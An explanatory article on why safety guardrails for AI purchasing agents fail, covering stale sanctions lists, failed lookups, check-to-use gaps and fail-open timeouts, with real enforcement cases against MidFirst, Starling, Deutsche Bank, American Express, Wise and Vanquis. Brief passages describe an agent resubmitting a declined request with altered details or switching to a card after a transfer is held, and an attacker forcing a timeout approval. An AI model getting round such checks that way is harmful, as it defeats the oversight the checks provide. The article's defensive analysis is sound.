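# Outdated lists, failed lookups and check-to-use gaps in the safety checks of AI agents

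## How a list-based check works and how it can be out of date

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by calling software tools in several steps. An agent with access to a company's purchasing system can find a supplier, place an order and pay for it. Before some of those steps, the law or company policy requires a check against a list that another organisation keeps, such as a treasury's list of sanctioned people and firms, a bank's record of cancelled payment credentials or a regulator's register of recalled products. The check normally runs in a guardrail, which is software outside or around the model that can allow, hold or block an action. A model can't learn from training whether a supplier came under sanctions this morning, so the guardrail has to look it up, and the accuracy of the result depends on the data it uses.

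Suppose a food distributor's purchasing agent is ready to buy 400 cases of peanut butter at 16:00 on a Tuesday. The guardrail makes three lookups. It checks the supplier's name against a sanctions list. It checks the agent's payment credential, a card number that the distributor's bank issued for the agent's purchases, against the bank's record of revocations. A revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or permission before its stated expiry. Finally, it checks the product and its lot number against a recall register. Each lookup relies on an authoritative source, the body or system whose record settles the question, and the distributor controls none of these sources.

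### From the source to the action

For the sanctions check, suppose that the treasury placed the supplier under sanctions (designated it) at 10:00 on Monday. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does this and keeps the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. OFAC adds and removes names "as necessary and appropriate" (OFAC, 2002) rather than on a timetable, so nobody can schedule downloads to fall just after a change.

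OFAC then publishes the list through its *Sanctions List Service*, which offers the full files, a smaller file of the latest changes, and an interface through which software can fetch the data automatically. The *OFAC SDN List Data Specification Notice* reproduces OFAC's statement that the online list gives "actual notice" of the agency's actions and that changes may appear there before they are formally published.

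Many companies buy a combined list from a vendor instead of reading the treasury's file themselves. The vendor collects the lists of several countries and puts them into one format. Suppose the vendor collects at 06:00 every day and the distributor downloads the vendor's file at 05:00 every day. The vendor picks up Monday's designation at 06:00 on Tuesday, an hour after the distributor's download, so the distributor doesn't get it until 05:00 on Wednesday. The two daily updates have produced a delay of 43 hours. At 16:00 on Tuesday, the guardrail searches its local copy, finds no match and allows the payment, so the agent pays a company under sanctions.

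The copy was 11 hours old measured from its download, but 34 hours old measured from 06:00 on Monday, when the vendor collected its contents. Its staleness, meaning the time since the local copy last agreed with the authoritative source, was 30 hours, because the two agreed until the designation. The guardrail cannot calculate staleness, because that requires data on the change it missed. If the vendor stamps each file with the time of collection, the guardrail can calculate the 34 hours since then, which is a safe upper bound on staleness. If the distributor sets a freshness limit, the greatest staleness it accepts for a given action, of 24 hours, the copy passes when its age is measured from the download but fails when it is measured from the collection, which stops the payment.

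A recent change in Britain shows how a newly downloaded list can still be out of date. Until January 2026 the UK published two overlapping sanctions lists, one of them from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). At 9am on 28 January it stopped updating the OFSI list but left it online for reference, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*. An OFSI notice on the old search tool says it covers only designations made up to that date. A person will probably read the notice, but a script that fetches the old file every hour will keep downloading a list that lacks every later designation. The government told firms that rely on a screening supplier to ask that supplier how the closure affected their data. It also stopped giving newly designated people and companies the old "Group ID" number, so software that had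 moved to the remaining list but still filed entries under that number could lose the newest names.

The other two lookups have their own chains. For credentials, the issuer can state how long a copy stays good. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker and colleagues, 2026) describes a published list of credential statuses with a "ttl" (time to live) value that sets the longest time a reader may keep a copy. The paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Because the list includes this limit, the distributor doesn't have to guess it.

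Official recall data is delayed at the source. In the United States, a company often announces a recall well before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has classified it by level of hazard and posted it, according to FDA's *Enforcement Reports*. The weekly report includes every recall the agency monitors, but only after classification, while the agency's press-release page is quicker but omits some recalls, according to the catalogue entry for FDA's *Enforcement Reports* (2021). An agent could therefore read the official report the minute it is released and still learn of a recall later than newspaper readers. The FDA also offers the data as a software feed, which would be an obvious source for a purchasing agent, but FDA's *Food Enforcement Overview* has a disclaimer against using that feed to issue public alerts.

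### Old copies, missing answers and late changes

In the sanctions example, the guardrail checked the local copy of the list and got a wrong result because the copy was old. All the software worked, so nothing in the logs would look like a fault.

The guardrail can at least detect a missing answer. Suppose the bank's revocation service does not respond when the guardrail checks the payment credential. The guardrail then cannot determine whether the credential is still valid or the bank cancelled it an hour ago after a theft. The danger is careless programming. If the timeout handler returns an empty result, the next step may wrongly treat "no reply" as "no revocation found".

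A correct answer can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. The guardrail looks up the peanut butter at 16:00 and correctly finds no recall. The agent then spends forty minutes settling a delivery slot and waiting for a manager's approval. The manufacturer recalls the lot at 16:20, and the agent pays at 16:40. Those forty minutes are the check-to-use gap, the time between a check and the action that relies on it. Programmers call the resulting flaw TOCTOU, for time of check to time of use, and knew it from Unix file handling decades before anyone built an agent. SANS, a security training organisation, traces it to the false assumption that nothing affecting the result of a check changes before the operation that depends on it.

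These faults need different fixes. Hourly downloads would have caught Monday's designation, but they can't catch a recall that arrives after the lookup. A backup server helps when the bank's service doesn't respond, but not when both servers hold the same old data.

Even an up-to-date list can give the wrong answer, because it may not name everyone to whom the prohibition applies. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is off limits if parties under sanctions together own half or more of it, whether or not its name is on the list. A name search will miss any such company that isn't listed. Adding ownership data does not solve the problem entirely, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a commentary on guidance that OFAC issued on 31 March 2026. Its clearest example is GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that managed money for the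 Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov after OFAC had designated him. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity fell below the 50 percent line. OFAC still imposed a penalty of $215,988,868 in June 2025, because the firm's managers knew from personal dealings that Kerimov kept an interest in the shares, which no list lookup could have shown. Recall entries have a similar weakness. A manufacturer may discover later that it should have included more lots, and until the FDA corrects the entry, a check will not flag the missing ones.

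A lookup can also match the wrong party, because different people can share a name and transliteration from Arabic or Russian makes false matches more likely. OFAC accepts in *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) that screening software will flag some transactions unrelated to its targets, and it wants a person to do some research when a transaction is flagged.

### Fail open, fail closed and hold

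When the check gives no usable answer, the guardrail can fail open, which lets the action go ahead, or fail closed, which blocks it. Engineers call the same two policies soft-fail and hard-fail when they deal with web certificates, the files a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. The guardrail can also hold the action, which means suspending it until somebody or something resolves the check.

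The choice between failing open, failing closed and holding has no effect when an old copy of the list returns "no match", because the guardrail treats that as a usable answer. With a freshness limit, the guardrail treats a copy that is too old as a missing answer, and the chosen policy then applies.

When a check raises an alert, OFAC in effect advises companies to hold the transaction. It recommends that they contact OFAC before blocking the transaction, unless the match is exact or they have other information that the party is a target. ("Blocking" in sanctions law means freezing the property, which is more serious than declining to send a payment.) But someone has to be available to resolve a hold, and the delivery slot or quoted price may expire before they do. If nobody reviews the hold, it has the same effect as a refusal but takes longer and is harder to notice.

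Engineers often say that a system should be "fail-safe", a term that is nearly useless here because it has opposite meanings in related fields. A fail-safe electronic door lock unlocks when the power goes out, while a lock that stays shut is called "fail secure". NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, uses the terms this way and prescribes fail-secure locks for most doors. In computer security, "fail-safe" can mean that a failure either blocks access or allows it. Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, records that people sometimes take it to mean failing open, so that access continues even for those who should not have it. The definition in NIST's *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers any shutdown that prevents damage to data, property or life, even one that might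 allow a security breach.

The confusion arises because a locked door makes the laboratory safer from thieves but less safe in an emergency, when rescuers need to get in. An unlocked door has the opposite effect. Locks can partly avoid this tradeoff, since the bulletin's two terms describe only the outside of the door, and most fail-secure doors still let people out. A purchasing agent's guardrail can partly avoid it too. If the sanctions service is down, the guardrail can stop payments and still let the agent cancel an order.

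### Two principles from 1975

Much of the thinking about defaults in computer security goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper set out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to list checks.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the system denies access unless it finds a reason to grant it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains and somebody fixes it. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The distributor, for example, would hear from an unpaid supplier within days but might not hear about a payment to a company under sanctions until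 an investigator called.

In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, Massacci objects that this reasoning depends on Saltzer and Schroeder's unstated assumption that people use the system to read information. If the system refuses Alice a further file, she still has what she had before, and no harm is done. Refusal can do harm when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection. The controllers could not reach their server, so they kept rebooting to try again, until the heating went off. The problem lasted a freezing week and ended only with manual disconnection. Massacci also points to the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, where anti-stall software acted on faulty sensor data and the pilots could not get control back. In both cases the "denied" state was the dangerous one. Hospitals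 have a similar problem with locked records. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on safe defaults, reports the argument that staff must sometimes get round access controls to save a patient.

Payments fall somewhere between the cases of Alice's file and the Finnish heaters. Leaving an invoice for peanut butter unpaid changes little for the distributor, but leaving one for a clinic's dialysis fluid unpaid has more serious consequences. Massacci offers no rule for telling such cases apart, and complains that official guidance doesn't either, since the US Department of Homeland Security requires organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, without saying how.

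The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder expected designers to propose saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and they asked for scepticism towards such proposals. If the authority changes, they wrote, "such remembered results must be systematically updated."

An agent can store results in the local copy of the list, in a supplier database with the entry "screened in March", and in its own working text, where a line from an early step records that the supplier passed. Later steps may rely on that line without a new lookup. Inside a single computer, the program that changes a permission can find and correct every stored result. A treasury cannot do this in the distributor's systems, so the condition cannot be fully met. A freshness limit and a second lookup just before payment are imperfect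 substitutes for it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles not as absolute rules but as warnings that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

### Lists of the forbidden and lists of the permitted

All three registers in the example list what the agent must not use, so a missing entry allows the action. A missing entry blocks the action when the list contains what is permitted, as in the distributor's own file of approved suppliers. If a download breaks off and leaves an empty sanctions list, every supplier passes the check. An empty approved-supplier file would block every supplier, and the purchasing department would soon report the problem.

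Ruohonen notes that only lists of what is permitted follow the 1975 principle. He also explains why lists of what is forbidden are still used. Web browsers use a list of known bad sites because there are billions of legitimate ones, too many to write down. A treasury could not list every lawful company either, but a distributor with a few hundred suppliers can list them all and then run the sanctions check as well.

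A list of permitted items gives protection when an old copy is missing an entry, because the check blocks anything not on the list. But an old copy can also contain an entry that the source has since removed, and the check then allows something that is no longer permitted. An old list of forbidden items has the opposite effects in both cases.

| Local copy is a | The source added an entry; the copy lacks it | The source removed an entry; the copy still has it |
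|---|---|---|
| List of the forbidden | Agent pays a party now under sanctions | Agent refuses a party that is lawful again |
| List of the permitted | Agent refuses a newly approved supplier | Agent pays a supplier whose approval has ended |

An outdated list is therefore dangerous when it is missing an addition to the forbidden items or a removal from the permitted ones. A payment card involves both kinds of list. The card number is a permission that the bank grants for several years, and the revocation record lists the exceptions. If a check hasn't received the latest revocations, it will continue to accept a revoked card until the card expires.

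## Sanctions lists that reached the bank too late

A designation takes effect at once. Anyone under US jurisdiction who holds the target's property must freeze it and stop dealing with the target. In the UK, a designation usually imposes an asset freeze, which binds everyone in the country as well as British nationals and companies abroad. The freeze also forbids making funds available to a company that the designated person owns or controls. Since 15 June 2022, UK civil penalties have rested on strict liability, so OFSI no longer has to show that a payer knew of a breach or had reasonable cause to suspect one. The lawyers Firth and O'Connor point out in *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) that a lack of fault can reduce a penalty but is not enough to avoid one. A company can't defend itself by showing that its copy of the list was out of date.

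Sending the money back doesn't solve the problem either, because the law requires the bank to freeze it. Once a US bank has received a payment order in which a blocked party has an interest, nobody may cancel or amend it without authorisation from OFAC. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes one failure in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026). A bank returned a payment to a sender who had just come under sanctions, when it should have frozen the money. A guardrail that finds a match late and automatically reverses the payment could make the same mistake.

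### Five transactions in one afternoon

At 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020, OFAC added two customers of MidFirst, a bank in Oklahoma City, to the SDN list under US rules against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Like most such orders, the executive order behind those rules lets OFAC add names at any time (Bracewell, 2022). Between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon, MidFirst processed five transactions worth $604,000 for the two customers, according to OFAC (2022). Over the next two weeks it processed 29 more, worth $9,879.02. The bank learned of the designations on 5 October, 14 days after OFAC made them, and promptly blocked the accounts.

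MidFirst paid a vendor to do its sanctions screening. Every day the vendor checked new customers and existing customers whose name or address had changed, but it checked the whole customer base only once a month. The bank believed the daily run covered everybody. The bank's own screening was also monthly, and its next run fell on the same day as the vendor's report. MidFirst could therefore hold a blocked person's account for up to 30 days without knowing it, depending on when the person was designated.

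The vendor may have had an up-to-date list, since it was screening new customers daily. For each existing customer, the bank was relying on the result of the last check, the kind of remembered result that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Downloading the list more often would not have updated those results.

Nightly screening of every customer, roughly what MidFirst thought it was buying, would not have helped much. A midnight run would have come more than eleven hours after the designation and six hours after the last of the five large transactions. By then about 98 percent of the value had moved, and the run would have stopped only the 29 small transactions.

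The $604,000 overstates the harm, because $400,000 of it was two transfers between one customer's accounts at MidFirst. Without them, the afternoon still accounts for $204,000 of about $214,000, or 95 percent.

OFAC issued a finding of violation, which is a formal finding without a fine. It faulted MidFirst because the bank had reason to know its vendor's screening schedule, and because two weeks of open accounts could have helped the customers move assets out of reach. It counted in the bank's favour that nearly all the value had moved within hours of the designation, and that screening had since improved. In November 2020 MidFirst arranged to receive notice of every list update and to rescreen all its customers by hand each time, and a month later the vendor began full screening more often.

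### How the delays add up

Under MidFirst's new procedure, a change to the list triggers the check. Most list checks instead use polling, in which software fetches a new copy or repeats the screening at a fixed interval, whether or not anything has changed. If a designation is equally likely to occur at any moment between two runs, the wait for the next run averages half the interval and can last the full interval. With monthly screening, the wait averages 15 days and can reach 30, and with daily screening it averages 12 hours and can reach 24.

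The source may delay an update, and each later stage adds more delay. OFSI aimed to update its old list within one working day of a new listing taking effect, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the British bank Starling. Among the firms in the FCA's 2026 review, about two thirds loaded updates within a day of notification and 76 percent screened names daily. Only around 44 percent reported resolving name alerts within one working day on average, and more than a quarter took three to five days. A firm that takes only a day each to load the list, screen names and resolve the alert may still freeze an account three days after publication.

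When the stages run at fixed hours, the delay depends on their order as well as their frequency. In the food distributor's case, the vendor collects the treasury's list at 06:00 and the distributor downloads the vendor's file at 05:00. A designation made at a random time of day waits an average of 12 hours for the vendor and then another 23 for the distributor, so the total delay averages 35 hours and can reach 47. Moving the distributor's download to 07:00 would reduce the average to 13 hours and the maximum to 25 with the same number of downloads.

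A fixed download schedule can also synchronize with the source's updates. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016) prove in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* that, for a given number of downloads, equal spacing minimizes the penalty for staleness. They also warn that equally spaced downloads may synchronize with the source's changes, which in the worst case leaves the copy out of date all the time. Sanctions lists carry some of this risk because officials tend to publish during office hours. If a treasury always published at 11:00 and a firm always downloaded at 10:30, every designation would wait 23 and a half hours, almost twice the 12 hours that the formula gives for a daily download.

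Computer scientists have also calculated how much of the time a polled copy is correct. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied this for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that change without notice. They assume that an item changes at random, independent moments at an average rate λ, which statisticians call a Poisson process. When a time t has passed since the last refresh, the probability that nothing has changed is e^(−λt). Averaging that probability over the whole interval from 0 to I gives the freshness, F:

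F = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

F is the fraction of the time during which the copy matches the source.

Suppose a treasury changes its list twice a week on average. This is within the range that *OFAC FAQ 65* gives insurers, from a few times a week to once a month. The rate λ is then 2/7 per day. With a daily refresh, λI is 0.286 and e^(−0.286) is 0.751, so F = 0.249/0.286 = 0.87, which means the copy is current 87 percent of the time. The same calculation gives these results for other intervals.

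| Refresh interval | Share of time the copy is current | Average wait for a new designation | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 25% | 7 days | 14 days |
| 1 day | 87% | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 99.4% | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

The percentages are rough. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their Poisson assumption on pages from 270 websites over four months, but governments designate people in batches, for example after an invasion. Li and colleagues note that systems driven by human behaviour often need more complicated models than a Poisson process.

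The result also depends on whether one counts whole lists or individual entries. The table treats the whole list as a single item that is either current or not. A copy that lacks one name out of 3,000 is more than 99.9 percent correct when counted by entry, but a bank checking against it could still miss an account held by the person left out.

### When the customer is in a hurry

A newly designated customer has a strong reason to move money while the bank's copy of the list is out of date, so a copy that is current 87 percent of the time is less safe than it would be if payments to sanctioned parties fell at random times. In some of the breach reports that the FCA analysed, customers had transferred funds out of an account shortly after a designation. OFAC did not say that MidFirst's two customers were reacting to the news, although the timing is consistent with it.

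Cho and Garcia-Molina's second measure, age, can mislead even more. It is the same as staleness, so it is zero while the copy is current. With two changes a week and a daily refresh, the bank waits an average of 12 hours to hear of a designation, but the average age is only about 64 minutes. The average age is so low because it includes all the days on which the treasury changed nothing. A manager who saw the 64-minute figure might think that the bank hears of a designation within about an hour.

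A better test compares the delay with how fast money leaves. At MidFirst, the five large transactions took place between 84 and 312 minutes after the designation. If a bank screens once a day, at an hour unrelated to the designation, a transaction s minutes after the designation has a 1 − s/1,440 chance of going through. That chance is 94 percent at 84 minutes and 78 percent at 312. With daily screening, then, an average of between $473,000 and $569,000 of the $604,000 would still have gone through. Screening every six hours would have let through an average of between 13 and 77 percent of the money, depending on when in the afternoon the largest transactions took place. Hourly screening would have stopped all five transactions if the bank needed no more than 24 minutes to load the new list and freeze the accounts.

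Screening daily instead of monthly shortens the average wait by a factor of 30. But at MidFirst, nightly screening would have stopped less than $10,000 of the nearly $614,000.

The purchasing agent has a somewhat easier problem, because a supplier under sanctions can't empty the distributor's account. The money normally leaves when an invoice falls due, and that date doesn't depend on the treasury's decisions. But a supplier can ask for early payment or offer a discount for it, and an agent that agrees within seconds lets the supplier choose when it gets paid. An unusual request for early payment is a good reason to fetch a new copy of the list before paying.

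### Starling and the 3,049 missing names

Starling, a bank that operates through a smartphone app, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. It rescreened them against the sanctions list every 14 days, an interval it had kept since its early days. Judging by the table above, that interval would have been a serious weakness on its own, but the bank had a much larger one.

From 20 July 2017 to 30 January 2023, because of a configuration error, automated screening compared individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or UK residence. The FCA found that this covered only 39 of the 3,088 designated persons on OFSI's list. Screening more often would not have added the other 3,049 to the comparison. At least one designated person opened an account.

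The bank's compliance staff discovered the error when they reviewed the system in January 2023 and saw that it had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. Seven months without one should have looked odd, because name matching normally produces many false alarms. After correcting the error, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. The bank had kept no statistics on alert volumes, so nobody could notice that they had fallen to zero. It had no formal method for testing the screening, at installation or afterwards, and no record that anyone had tested it. Compliance staff had done no assurance review of sanctions screening before 2023, and the bank had rated its sanctions risk as low.

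The FCA had noticed part of the problem by March 2021, when it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against the records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to Britain without the authorities knowing and open an account. People at the bank seem to have known about the narrow screening almost two years before they corrected it.

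The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426. The fine also covers 54,359 accounts that the bank opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to, so it is a poor measure of what the screening error alone cost.

A lack of true matches would not have revealed the fault, since 95 percent of the firms that told the FCA they screen customers repeatedly had found none among their clients since 2022. False alarms at least show that the comparison is running. A more direct method is to submit a listed name on purpose and see whether the guardrail stops it. The FCA tests firms' systems this way. When the test names matched the list exactly, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right party, compared with 75 percent when the names had small changes such as a different spelling. At Starling, a single name drawn at random from the full list would have had a 99 percent chance of exposing the error. A guardrail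 could run such a test every time it loads a new copy of the list.

### Okko and its owners

Deutsche Bank's London branch made a forbidden payment to Okko, a Russian video-streaming service. The branch had the new designation of Okko's owner in its screening data, but the list didn't name Okko itself. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, owned Okko when the UK designated the bank on 6 April 2022. On 17 May, Sberbank sold Okko to JSC New Opportunities. The Next Web (2026) reported that the buyer was a Moscow company less than two months old, with capital of 10,000 roubles, about $175. The UK designated JSC New Opportunities at 11:00 on 29 June. Because Okko's legal position depended on its owner, it was under the asset freeze from 6 April, outside it from 17 May and under it again from 29 June.

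The branch processed a payment of £356,429.27 to Okko on the day of the June designation and released the funds on 30 June, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) on Deutsche Bank. It processed a second payment, of £279,189.48, on 27 July and released it the next day. The bank's vendor had already added JSC New Opportunities to its data but had no record of who owned Okko, so screening Okko's name raised no alert either time.

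Faster updates would not have stopped the second payment, since the vendor's data still lacked the ownership link four weeks after the designation. News articles had reported the sale in May, but OFSI found no evidence that the bank or its vendor knew of them. Russia was also removing ownership information from its public registers at the time. In its statement of reasons for the designation, the UK government noted that digital companies once owned by Sberbank had passed to JSC New Opportunities. Name-matching software does not use such statements. An agent built on a language model could read the statement and look for payees that Sberbank used to own, but it would still need ownership records to find them.

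OFSI fined the bank £165,000, after reducing a starting figure of £300,000 by 45 percent because the bank disclosed the payments and settled. OFSI accepted that the bank neither knew of the breach nor had cause to suspect it, which would have ruled out a civil penalty under the old test. OFSI did not treat a larger payment to Okko, £1,129,785.87 in April 2022, as a breach because it was made before strict liability took effect.

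OFSI treated the timing of the June payment as a mitigating factor. It wrote that it "does not necessarily expect" automated screening to stop payments completed very close to a designation, and it included this one in the penalty only because of the second payment a month later. Firth and O'Connor read this as some tolerance for isolated failures at the moment of designation. OFSI still found that the June payment was a breach, so companies are not guaranteed leniency in such cases.

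The customer behind these payments was probably Apple. In March 2026 OFSI fined the company's Irish subsidiary, Apple Distribution International, £390,000 for two payments to Okko with the same amounts and release dates (*Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026). Firth and O'Connor infer that both penalties concern the same transactions, but OFSI has not confirmed this. The subsidiary ordered the first payment on 6 June, 23 days before the designation, when Okko was not yet subject to the freeze. Even with perfect ownership data, a check that day would have correctly cleared it. The funds moved on 30 June, and OFSI held the subsidiary responsible for not cancelling the order in the meantime. An agent that schedules payments in advance needs to repeat the check just before the money is released.

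### How fast regulators expect screening to be

Lawyers disagreed about what MidFirst meant for other companies. The law firm Hunton, in *OFAC to Banks*, read the case as an instruction to monitor continuously, although it conceded that there is no fixed screening requirement. Bracewell called a 30-day interval insufficient now that OFAC makes daily updates across its sanctions programmes. John Smith of Morrison Foerster (2022) took the milder view that OFAC wanted every bank to call its vendor and make sure the vendor regularly screened both new and existing customers.

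OFAC's statements support Smith. In the MidFirst announcement, OFAC wrote that there is no "one-size-fits all" approach to screening and that each institution should set the frequency according to its own sanctions risk. Its standing advice to banks, as worded in 2015, also leaves the frequency to internal policies but warns that a missed target could lead to enforcement action and bad publicity. OFAC also counted it in MidFirst's favour that 98 percent of the value moved within hours, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted real-time screening.

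Hunton's reading is still sensible practical advice, because the freedom to choose a frequency doesn't protect a company from liability. According to OFAC, no law requires a bank to scan names or use software, but the law forbids doing business with a target or failing to block its property. A company could screen weekly without breaking any rule, yet break the law by paying a supplier that OFAC designated the day after a screening. *OFAC FAQ 65* warns insurers that checking their database quarterly could make them three months late in freezing assets.

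OFAC and OFSI were both most lenient about payments made soon after a designation. This is fair, because a bank can do little in so short a time. But almost all the money at MidFirst moved in those hours, so the threat of a penalty gives firms the least reason to reduce the delays that do the most damage.

Instant payments make the choice harder because they arrive within seconds. In guidance from September 2022, OFAC left it to each bank to decide "whether and how to screen" them. It considers purely domestic instant payments less risky, since it expects US banks at both ends to have screened their own customers. It also said that the speed of these systems should not discourage banks from having controls, and it encouraged developers to design the systems so that a suspicious payment can be held outside the automatic process while the bank investigates.

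In the EU, payment providers (PSPs) that offer instant transfers in euros must check their own customers (PSUs) immediately after any new or amended asset freeze enters into force, and at least once every calendar day (Better Regulation, *Article 5d Screening of PSUs by PSPs that offer instant credit transfers*, 2024). The first requirement resembles the procedure that MidFirst adopted after its violations, and the daily check limits the damage if a provider misses an update.

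In return, providers stop screening each instant transfer against the EU's asset-freeze lists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) explains that screening every transfer flagged a very high number of them, mostly falsely, and that providers rejected the flagged payments because they had only seconds to investigate. When Starling Bank reviewed 3,988,143 past payments, including international ones, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments.

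The EU can drop the check on each transfer because the providers at both ends must screen their customers daily. If a distributor's agent pays a supplier through a bank outside such a scheme, the distributor can't assume that anyone at the other end has screened the supplier, so its own guardrail has to do so before each payment.

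## Payments allowed while a sanctions check was unresolved

MidFirst's customers moved most of their money before the bank knew of the designations. In the cases below, the software had found the right name on the list and raised an alert, but the customers could still withdraw or spend money. Faster list updates would have done little to prevent this, because it depended on what the company's systems and staff did after the alert.

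### A timeout that approved the applicant

On 26 March 2015, Gerhard Wisser applied for a prepaid American Express GlobalTravel Card at a bank outside the United States. OFAC had put him on its SDN list more than six years earlier, so an outdated list was not the problem. When the bank entered his details, American Express's screening engine found a possible match and returned several "declined" messages, according to OFAC (2020).

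The bank's repeated attempts eventually made the engine time out, which triggered an automatic approval. The engine sent the application to a queue for manual review only after approving it. An American Express analyst looked at it the same day, wrongly decided that the applicant was not the Wisser on the sanctions list, and put him on the company's "Accept List". OFAC doesn't explain what that list was for, but companies usually keep such lists to stop their software from flagging the same customer again.

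Wisser loaded about $17,655 onto the card that day in two transactions. By 19 May he had withdrawn nearly all of it in about 39 transactions at cash machines in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. OFAC's total of 41 transactions worth $35,246.82 includes almost every dollar twice, once when he loaded it and once when he withdrew it.

Wisser got the card because of the timeout rule, since the engine had declined every attempt it processed. He kept it for eight weeks because of the analyst's mistake. If the analyst had decided correctly on 26 March, American Express could have frozen the balance before most of the withdrawals. OFAC gives no times for the two loads, so they may have come before or after the analyst's decision. It also doesn't say whether a declined application would have gone to the same analyst. If so, the analyst might have approved Wisser even without the timeout.

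OFAC called the automatic approval a "critical shortcoming" of the compliance programme and attributed the analyst's mistake to human error. The automatic approval does seem the more serious fault, because the timeout rule applied to anyone whose application the engine failed to process in time, while the analyst misjudged one applicant. American Express had reported the case itself, and OFAC issued a finding of violation without a fine.

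This was worse than an ordinary fail-open, because the engine already had a usable answer and the timeout replaced it. A guardrail can avoid this by storing the refusal against the applicant or supplier, so that every later attempt gets the same answer until a reviewer changes it. This precaution is more important with agents, because software that calls tools often retries failed calls automatically, and an agent that receives "declined" may resubmit the request with slightly different details. OFAC doesn't suggest that the bank overloaded the engine deliberately, but an attacker who knew the rule could have.

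### A suspended account with a working card

Wise, a British payments company, screened its customers and the owners and directors of its business customers. When the software found a possible match, Wise suspended the customer's profile, which stopped transfers into and out of the account. But under Wise's policy, the customer's debit card kept working until staff had resolved the match.

On 29 June 2022 the UK designated a person who owned or controlled one of Wise's business customers. The next morning an employee of that business used a debit card in the designated person's name to withdraw £250 in cash. OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023) gives the time of each step.

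| Event | Time | Since the previous event | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFSI adds the person to its list | Wed 29 June, 11:05 | | |
| Vendor adds the person to its copy | Thu 30 June, 00:59 | 13 h 54 min | 13 h 54 min |
| Wise's software raises an alert; Wise suspends the account | Thu 30 June, 04:20 | 3 h 21 min | 17 h 15 min |
| Employee withdraws £250 | Thu 30 June, 07:25 | 3 h 5 min | 20 h 20 min |
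| Wise's staff first review the alert | Fri 1 July, 05:24 | 21 h 59 min | 42 h 19 min |
| Wise blocks the card | Mon 4 July, 11:02 | 77 h 38 min | 119 h 57 min |

The new name took 17 hours and 15 minutes to produce an alert. Wise then took 102 hours and 42 minutes to block the card, 86 percent of the total delay.

A faster vendor might not have prevented the withdrawal. If the alert had come at the moment of listing and staff had still taken 25 hours to look at it, the first review would have been at 12:09 on Thursday, nearly five hours after the employee took out the cash. The actual first review didn't block the card either. The reviewer judged the match likely to be true and, as the policy required, passed it to a team of sanctions specialists, who didn't look at it that Friday and didn't work at weekends. The card therefore kept working for three days after a member of staff had concluded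 that its holder was probably under sanctions. An automatic block at 04:20 would have stopped the withdrawal, which happened three hours later.

The FCA describes a similar mistake at a retail bank, where staff put markers on a frozen customer's account but did not cancel the products linked to it, so a debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through. The food distributor's agent may also have several ways to pay one supplier, such as a bank transfer, a card and a payment scheduled weeks earlier. If the guardrail holds only the transfer, the agent may try the card next to finish the task. The hold has to apply to the supplier, whichever tool the agent uses.

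### Vanquis and the one-day target

Vanquis, a British bank that issues credit cards, restricted an account only after its staff had confirmed a match. OFSI warned the bank a day ahead that a suspected customer would be designated under counter-terrorism sanctions and come under an asset freeze, but didn't name the customer. On the day of the designation, OFSI updated its list and emailed subscribers.

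At about 08:30 the following day, Vanquis's software correctly flagged the customer and put the alert in a queue. At 09:43 the customer withdrew £200 in cash. The customer spent another £8.99 five days after the designation, and Vanquis restricted the account on the eighth day, according to OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2025).

The delay began with an unrelated fault in Vanquis's screening system, which had wrongly closed a number of alerts as duplicates. After finding the fault in 2024, the bank generated a large number of alerts for manual review and moved staff from its first-review team to check them. New alerts had to wait, and the customer's alert waited a week. Once somebody opened it, the bank completed both stages of its review and restricted the account on the same day.

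Vanquis aimed to review alerts within one day, but meeting that target would not have stopped the £200 cash withdrawal. A review finished at 08:30 the next morning would have come almost 23 hours after the withdrawal, in time to stop only the £8.99 purchase. To stop the withdrawal, staff would have needed to finish both stages within 73 minutes. An automatic hold at 08:30 on the first day would have stopped both transactions, however long the review queue was.

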